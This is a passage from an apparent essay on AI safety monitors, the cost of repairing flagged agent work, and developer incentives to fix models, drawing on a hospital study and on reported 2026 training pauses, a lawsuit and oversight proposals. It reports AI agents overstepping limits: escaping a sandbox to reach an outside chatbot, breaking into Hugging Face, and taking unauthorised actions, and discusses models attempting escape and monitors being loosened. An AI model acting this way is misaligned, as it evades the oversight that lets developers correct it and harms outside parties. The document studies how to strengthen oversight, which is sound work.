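| 1 in 10,000 | 830 | 39,996 | 98% | 1% |

The better a model already behaves, the less handling of flagged work a developer saves by improving it further. When each discard loses a lot of work, the developer's main incentive is to work on the monitor, either by making it more accurate or by loosening it. The history of Fable's classifiers fits this, since complaints led to changes in the classifiers and the rules they enforce.

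Cheap repair also changes which cost is largest. When the developer discards flagged work, its $68,000 share of the damage from missed actions is under 7% of its total cost. When it repairs the work for $1 a flag, the same $68,000 is 58% of the total, because handling all the flags costs only about $48,000. The developer then has less reason overall to act, but more of that reason comes from real harm. I think this is a serious weakness in the case against cheap repair, because most of the pressure that repair removes was not pressure to fix the model.

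### Quick fixes in hospitals

Outside AI, there is good evidence that quick fixes can keep people from reporting the causes of a problem. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. Of the 194 failures they recorded, 166 were problems, such as missing medication, broken equipment or the wrong food tray, and 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for a procedure she didn't need.

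Tucker and Edmondson distinguish *first-order* from *second-order* problem solving. In the first, a nurse does what it takes to continue the patient's care. One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift and took several sets from another unit, which may have left that unit short. In the second, the nurse also does something about the cause, even if only by telling someone who could deal with it. Nurses responded to 93% of the problems with the quick fix alone, even though the researchers counted anything that drew attention to a problem as second-order. According to PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, a patient-safety article on related work by Tucker and others, a nurse's report led to a change in the system only once.

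The nurses were conscientious, typically staying about 45 minutes after their shifts, unpaid, to finish caring for patients. But they had little spare time, and most of those interviewed thought their managers expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone. Seven of nine also said they felt gratified when they got around an obstacle. Tucker and Edmondson call the result an "illusory equilibrium," in which each problem seems to go away but the cause remains and the staff gradually burn out.

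An automatic retry is a first-order fix, which gets the task done without addressing why the first attempt failed. The people who could retrain the model may never hear about that attempt. Similarly, when a nurse borrows sheets from down the hall, the hospital's linen department is unlikely to find out. The comparison is closest when one company builds the model and another runs the monitor, because the second company can repair the work without ever sending a report.

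The comparison is weaker when the developer runs the monitor itself. A nurse has to leave a patient to report a problem, while software can record every repair with almost no extra work. Part of the problem in hospitals is also that quick fixes take time. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to coping with failures, which left them less time to investigate causes. By that reasoning, faster repairs should free people to look into causes, though only if their managers want them to.

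The study also has no comparison group in which quick fixes were difficult, so we can't tell whether nurses would have reported more problems if they couldn't work around them. The researchers mostly chose hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, and about a third of the observation was at one small hospital. Most of the failures were inconveniences, far less serious than a deleted database. The study is good evidence that an organisation can fix the same problem repeatedly without learning from it, but weaker evidence that making the fix harder would help.

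### Whether developers would withdraw a misbehaving model

The burden of handling flagged work matters less if a developer will stop using a model once there is clear evidence that it has a dangerous disposition. *Catching AIs red-handed*, a post from Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, calls this the "catch-then-shut-down plan" and says it is plausible that developers would stop using a model after catching it trying to escape.

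Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, was more doubtful in his August 2024 essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He argued that people inside the company could explain away an escape attempt as one of the odd things models sometimes do, and that a company in a close race would have strong reasons to believe them. A later Redwood post, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, argues that safety researchers should plan for developers who knowingly keep using a model that secretly works against them. It adds that such a developer might at least put a much larger share of its resources into reducing the risk.

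Shlegeris's concern doesn't depend on repair being cheap. A company might keep a misbehaving model because the model is worth billions of dollars, even if every flag were very expensive to handle. Cheap repair would make keeping the model easier to defend, though, since managers could point out that the system had dealt with every case it found.

OpenAI reports making a decision of this kind. After catching misaligned actions by a model its staff were using, it put the model back into use behind a stronger monitor. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low in severity. The replay tested the monitor, and the model still attempted actions it shouldn't have.

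### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some work after incidents in 2026, which they might not have done if handling costs were their only concern. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a break-in by the company's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk.

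Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that it didn't need a pause on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This is close to what the incentive argument predicts, since a developer that trusts its safeguards has less reason to stop and work on the model. But by September 1, Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Mills and Sabin's (2026) *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

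OpenAI's second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During training, an agent had got around the limits of its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, gives the details. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company decided not to restart the training run, even though the run's rewards already penalised such escapes. Instead, it planned a new run with more alignment work.

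This is an unusually large discard. To change the model's disposition, OpenAI gave up a training run on its newest model over behaviour that it considered less serious than the earlier incidents. It also blocked the route the agent had used, but it evidently didn't think that repair was enough to let the run continue.

The decision counts only somewhat against Shlegeris's prediction. The run had no customers yet, and ChatGPT and the public API kept working throughout. The agent had also gone too far in pursuing its task, which is less alarming than deliberately trying to escape its developer's control. A harder test would be withdrawing a widely used product for months.

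OpenAI did accept some commercial cost that month by delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over a fault in the model itself. The model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to a company statement quoted by Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers," according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Each week of the pause costs Anthropic sales, so it has a strong reason to improve the classifiers quickly. It has no comparable reason to make the model itself less willing to help with an attack, unless doing so would let it release sooner.

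The company separately delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models, after dozens of earlier moves to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

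Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks. But if investors don't punish a pause, other companies can afford to copy it. However, a pause that costs a company almost nothing gives it little reason to build a better model and avoid the next one.

Amodei prefers pauses to limits on computing power because, as CyberScoop reports, he thinks pauses create incentives to build safer technology. Whether they do depends on the condition for ending the pause. A company that may resume once its monitor is good enough will work on the monitor, but it will also have to work on the model if it must show that the model behaves well without the monitor.

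### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and "only one of 80 known incidents." The suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. No court has ruled on the claims.

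Lawsuits affect the share of the damage that a developer bears, which matters most to the incentive argument. In the 10-million-action example, a developer that repaired flagged work wouldn't pay for retraining if it bore 2% of the damage, but it would at 6%. If courts can raise that share by even a few percentage points, a developer may fix the model and also keep its cheap repairs.

Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he also wants regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own" because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that the worst accidents could cost more than any company can pay, so even a developer that expected to lose in court would give them too little weight.

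A suit that cites 80 known incidents may also discourage record-keeping. A developer that investigates its repaired cases creates documents that a prosecutor can use to show it knew about the problem. Its lawyers might then prefer a system that makes repairs without documenting them. A court could reduce this risk by treating a failure to investigate as stronger evidence of carelessness than a thorough investigation that found faults.

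### Publishing raw flag rates

A developer could publish each model's raw flag rate, so that customers and regulators could see problems that repairs would otherwise hide. This number would be almost useless on its own, because nobody outside the company could tell whether a change in it came from the model or the monitor. In the example, halving the agent's dangerous actions lowers the raw flag rate from 0.48% to 0.44%, but so does a small change to the monitor that cuts its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 0.36%.

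The developer would need to run the same monitor on the old and new models, give both similar work, and publish the share of flags that were correct. It should also report how many known bad actions the monitor catches, because it could otherwise lower the rate by loosening the monitor.

Outsiders would still depend on the company to choose what to publish. Amodei conceded this about Anthropic's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, writing, "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

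### Investigating a sample of repaired cases

Investigating a random sample of repaired cases would supply the missing information with modest effort. If people spent ten minutes on each of the 48,260 flags in the example, they would need about 8,000 hours. A random sample of 500 would take 83 hours and contain about 86 correct flags, which would put the share of correct flags at 17%, give or take about three percentage points. Those 86 cases would also show what the model had tried to do, which the developer needs to know before retraining it.

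This would be the AI equivalent of the second-order step that the nurses rarely took. Some developers have started to formalise it for serious cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* lists investigations of misalignment incidents among the things a company should document before continuing a large training run. Repairs during everyday use are less dramatic, so they are easier to leave out.

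Sampling flags gives no information about the actions the monitor missed. In the example, about one in 5,850 unflagged actions is a miss, so a random sample of 500 would most likely contain none. Investigators would do better to look at actions that scored just below the threshold, or to search for damage afterwards.

### Limiting repairs

Claude Code and Codex already limit how many denials an agent can receive in a session or turn. A developer could set a similar limit for a whole model, and stop using it for a certain kind of task after a given number of confirmed attempts at, say, deleting other people's data. Repairs would take little effort up to that limit, but reaching it would mean losing the use of the model for those tasks, which would restore the developer's incentive to fix the model.

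The limit would have to count confirmed cases. A limit on raw flags would penalize developers for using strict monitors, since even a perfectly behaved agent would draw 40,000 false flags a year in the example. Developers could most easily stay under such a limit by loosening their monitors.

Counting confirmed cases instead tempts reviewers to confirm too few, because they know what will happen if they find too many. OpenAI's rule for training runs partly avoids this problem. Staff must pause a run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That rule is practical for a few training runs with rare alerts. Applied to 48,260 flags a year, it would stop the agent more than 100 times a day unless staff dismissed nearly all of them, and people who dismiss alerts all day are likely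 to become careless.

### Separating the threshold from the cost

A manager who answers for sales has a reason to prefer a lenient monitor, so a developer could let someone else decide how strict the monitor should be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) only partly separates decisions about safeguards from responsibility for sales. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the leaders who can approve or reject its recommendations are also responsible for the company's revenue. A board committee oversees their decisions.

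Outside assessors are more independent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The assessors evaluate OpenAI's safeguards but don't set the thresholds. Amodei's proposal goes further by letting a federal centre decide when a company has to pause.

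Someone who loses nothing from false flags may make the opposite mistake and set a threshold so strict that people bypass the monitor, as many users of coding agents did with permission prompts. An independent judge would therefore need to weigh both the harm to outsiders and the work that users lose. Easy repair makes this simpler, because users then lose much less under a strict threshold.
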